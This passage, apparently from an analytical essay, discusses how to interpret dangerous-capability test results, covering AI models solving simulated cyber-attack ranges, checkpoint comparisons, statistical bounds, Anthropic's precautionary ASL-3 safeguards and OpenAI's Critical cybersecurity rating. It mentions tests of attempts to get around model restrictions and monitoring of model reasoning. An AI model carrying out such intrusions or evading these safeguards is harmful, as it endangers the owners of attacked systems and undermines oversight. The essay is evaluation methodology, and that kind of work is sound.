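AISI had seen the earlier progress and built harder ranges in response, but it still misjudged the timing. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Over the year AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability. The partial results were a good reason to expect that a model would eventually solve Zero Energy. But AISI couldn't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones, so a trend fitted to steps on The Last Ones could not have predicted when that would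 happen.

### Two checkpoints of one model

Published results for separate checkpoints are rare. Yellow's news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's tests of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and GPT-5.5 did not succeed in any run.

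Chance could explain this apparent crossing between two checkpoints. Suppose the earlier checkpoint had also failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and the three successes fell at random among their twenty attempts, all three would belong to the newer checkpoint 11% of the time. On The Last Ones, the newer of two equally capable checkpoints would do better by at least the observed margin 18% of the time. Both results suggest improvement, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish exactly when it happened.

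The number of attempts also affects when a capability appears to emerge. If evaluators set the threshold at one success, a checkpoint with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of reaching it in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. A threshold based on a success rate avoids this problem, although evaluators still need enough attempts to estimate the rate.

The next table applies each clean record's upper bound to the model or checkpoint that came after it. If the bound still held, the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one would be at most the figure in the last column. The bounds are based on assumed counts of twelve attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and ten for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint.

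| Clean record | 95% upper bound | Later result | Chance if the bound still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy | 22% | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 | 1 in 16 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy | 22% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | 1 in 74 million |
| Earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint on Cooling Tower | 26% | Newer checkpoint, 3 of 10 | 50% |

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's results were compatible with the 26% bound from the earlier one, whereas the bound from GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely for its successors. We would expect this difference if neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than successive models. But one pair of checkpoints is weak evidence, and the newer checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts are also compatible with a success rate well above 26%.

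### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

A clean record can also end without a test showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combined stronger security against theft of the model's parameters with measures to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these protections. It applied them as a precaution because it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

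Anthropic had warning from earlier tests. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 protections. In a later trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and Anthropic kept that model under its lower standard of protection.

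Claude Opus 4 is therefore neither a clean test nor an observed onset. The last definite observation is that the earlier models were below the threshold. Recording Claude Opus 4 as an onset might overstate how soon models cross the threshold, while recording it as clean would ignore the reason for the decision. Under Laplace's rule, recording it as an onset gives twice the probability that the next comparable model will cross as recording it as clean, no matter how many earlier models were clean. If a decision depends on that difference, the analyst should report both figures.

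The decision to strengthen safeguards did not require settling whether the model had the dangerous capability. A developer that waits for a definite positive result may already have released a dangerous model. Acting when a test can no longer rule out the capability avoids this, but sometimes adds safeguards that weren't needed.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI also began with a precaution, but a definite rating followed within months. Its policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

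OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, which is below Critical. While still testing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. When it released the model in September 2026, it said the model met that threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench, where the previous model had scored 78.5%, and found two previously undocumented vulnerabilities during OpenAI's tests.

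OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI also describes monitoring all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and using an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

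AISI's results from Zero Energy, published in December, support the Critical rating because they bear directly on the second way of reaching the threshold. But Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because Zero Energy followed many good security practices but had no active defenders, and the models began with extra access. Whether a test shows a model has crossed the threshold depends partly on what counts as "hardened". By Irregular's stricter description, the record was still clean after OpenAI had declared the threshold met.

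### What the comparison leaves open

These cases can't show how often clean records end, because they were included only because their records ended. Estimating that rate would require a list of all the dangerous-capability tests that evaluators run, including those that every model still fails. A selection of dramatic crossings would leave out results such as GPT-6 Astra's evasion score, which barely changed.

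The cases also don't supply a hazard rate for a training run, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are separate models. Their results establish at most that the ability to solve Zero Energy under AISI's conditions appeared somewhere between the two models. They don't show whether it appeared early or late in GPT-6 Astra's training, or whether it appeared abruptly. The tests also changed, from a small network with a planted weakness to a hardened network without one, so the dates of the two crossings don't measure progress on a single scale.

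If OpenAI has kept earlier checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, evaluators could learn much more by testing them on Zero Energy. At that model's median cost of $429 per solve, ten attempts with each of twenty checkpoints would cost about $86,000. If the ability persists once it appears, evaluators could use a binary search to find the first checkpoint that has it, testing at most five checkpoints for about $21,000. Failed attempts might cost more because they would run until they reached the time or token limit.
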